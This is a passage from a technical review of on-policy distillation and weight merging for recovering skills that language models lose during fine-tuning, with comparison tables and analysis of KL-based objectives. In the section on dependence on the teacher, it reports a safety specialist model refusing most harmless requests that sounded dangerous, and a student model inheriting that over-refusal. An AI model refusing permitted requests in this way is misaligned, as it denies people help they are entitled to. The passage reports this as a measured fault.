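Xie and colleagues started from the models' shared base, so their main results concern adding skills rather than restoring lost ones. On-policy distillation did preserve skills outside the training data slightly better than SFT. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on agent tasks, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 27.1 to 24.9 with SFT and to 26.9 with on-policy distillation.

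Merging weights needs no training at all. The simplest version averages the parameters of several checkpoints. A variant called TIES first discards all but the largest changes that each checkpoint made to the starting model. Qiu compared these repairs on the five-stage model:

| Repair | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.7 | 61.2 | 39.3 |
| distillation from stage checkpoints | 37.3 | 66.5 | 53.6 |
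| TIES merge of stage checkpoints | 37.1 | 66.6 | 48.6 |
| plain average of the original specialists | 35.3 | 61.9 | 50.2 |
| TIES merge of the original specialists | 42.7 | 68.1 | 54.6 |

With the same stored checkpoints, merging restored as much mathematical and coding ability as distillation did, though it lowered instruction following from 36.3 to 30.6. Merging the original specialists worked even better. The conditions favoured merging, because all the specialists came from the same model and differed from it by at most 0.5% in the size of their weights.

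Other results are less encouraging. A plain average of the four *ACLArena* checkpoints raised the AIME score only to 14.8 and cut the shopping score from 29.6 to 11.8. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the best merges recovered 99% of the specialists' gains at 8B but only 87% at 1.7B, and did worse when the specialists' skills overlapped. Merging takes minutes, so it is worth trying before distillation, but the merged model needs testing on every skill that matters.

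### Dependence on the teacher

Distillation passes on the teacher's faults along with its abilities. Qiu's safety specialist answered only 25% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The student answered 95% of them before the recovery stage and fewer than 27% afterwards. The headline average obscures this drop because two of its three safety tests reward refusal. When Qiu weighted refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones equally, the gain from recovery shrank from 5.8 points to 1.1.

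A student can gain a smaller share of a stronger teacher's improvements. When Xie and colleagues replaced 1.7B specialists with 8B ones for a 1.7B student, the share of the teachers' gains that on-policy distillation transferred fell from 97% to 77% in the setting that included mathematics. The larger teachers had more to pass on, so the student may still have scored higher. SFT transferred 93% from the same teachers but lowered scores on other skills by nine points, compared with two for distillation.

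*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success: the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not encountered in training. An earlier checkpoint of the student easily meets the first condition but seems to fail the second. The recoveries above suggest that it is enough for the teacher to have an ability that the student has lost.

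The signal can also be noisy. At the position of "46" in the pens example, the advantage is −2.71 or +0.34, depending on which number the student samples, although the average is −0.58. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a study of such failures, describes this sampled-token signal as brittle on long tasks. Comparing the models' full next-token distributions removes this source of noise. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 does this with more than ten teachers.

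Reverse KL penalises outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, but gives no signal about good options that the student never samples. On search tasks, Wang and colleagues saw the student use fewer and fewer strategies until training collapsed. They prevented this by adding a forward KL term, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, at positions where the teacher was uncertain.

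The teacher's ability also limits what the student can learn from this signal. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how MiMo-V2.5 gets around this limit by adding an outcome reward to the teacher's signal. MiMo-V2.5 also uses a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, to limit drift on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

### Losses from preference tuning itself

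The losses in these cases came from training on documents, tool use, safety and other skills, and none was a drop in mathematics or coding ability caused by DPO.

The closest case is *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 30B model through a series of reinforcement learning stages. It reports that RLHF can weaken instruction following and that some training with verifiable rewards shortens the model's reasoning, which can hurt mathematics. To recover lost ability, it added a distillation stage, with the SFT checkpoint as the mathematics teacher and a checkpoint tuned with RLHF as the chat teacher. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the 2025 AIME score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. However, the distillation stage came before the main RLHF stage, so it could not have repaired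 any damage from that stage.

The method should work after DPO. If DPO's reference model is the teacher, a token's advantage is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$, which is its implicit reward divided by $-\beta$. Distillation would then directly reverse what DPO changed in the responses that the model now writes. This applies the KL penalty from the RLHF objective after DPO, using fresh samples on prompts the developer chooses.

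The choice of prompts matters because, on chat prompts, the same signal would undo the preference training. A direct test could start from the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model whose GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to 49.8 after DPO. The original checkpoint would serve as the teacher on mathematics prompts only, and researchers would then measure both GSM8K and chat quality. The obvious baseline would be a plain average of the two checkpoints' weights.
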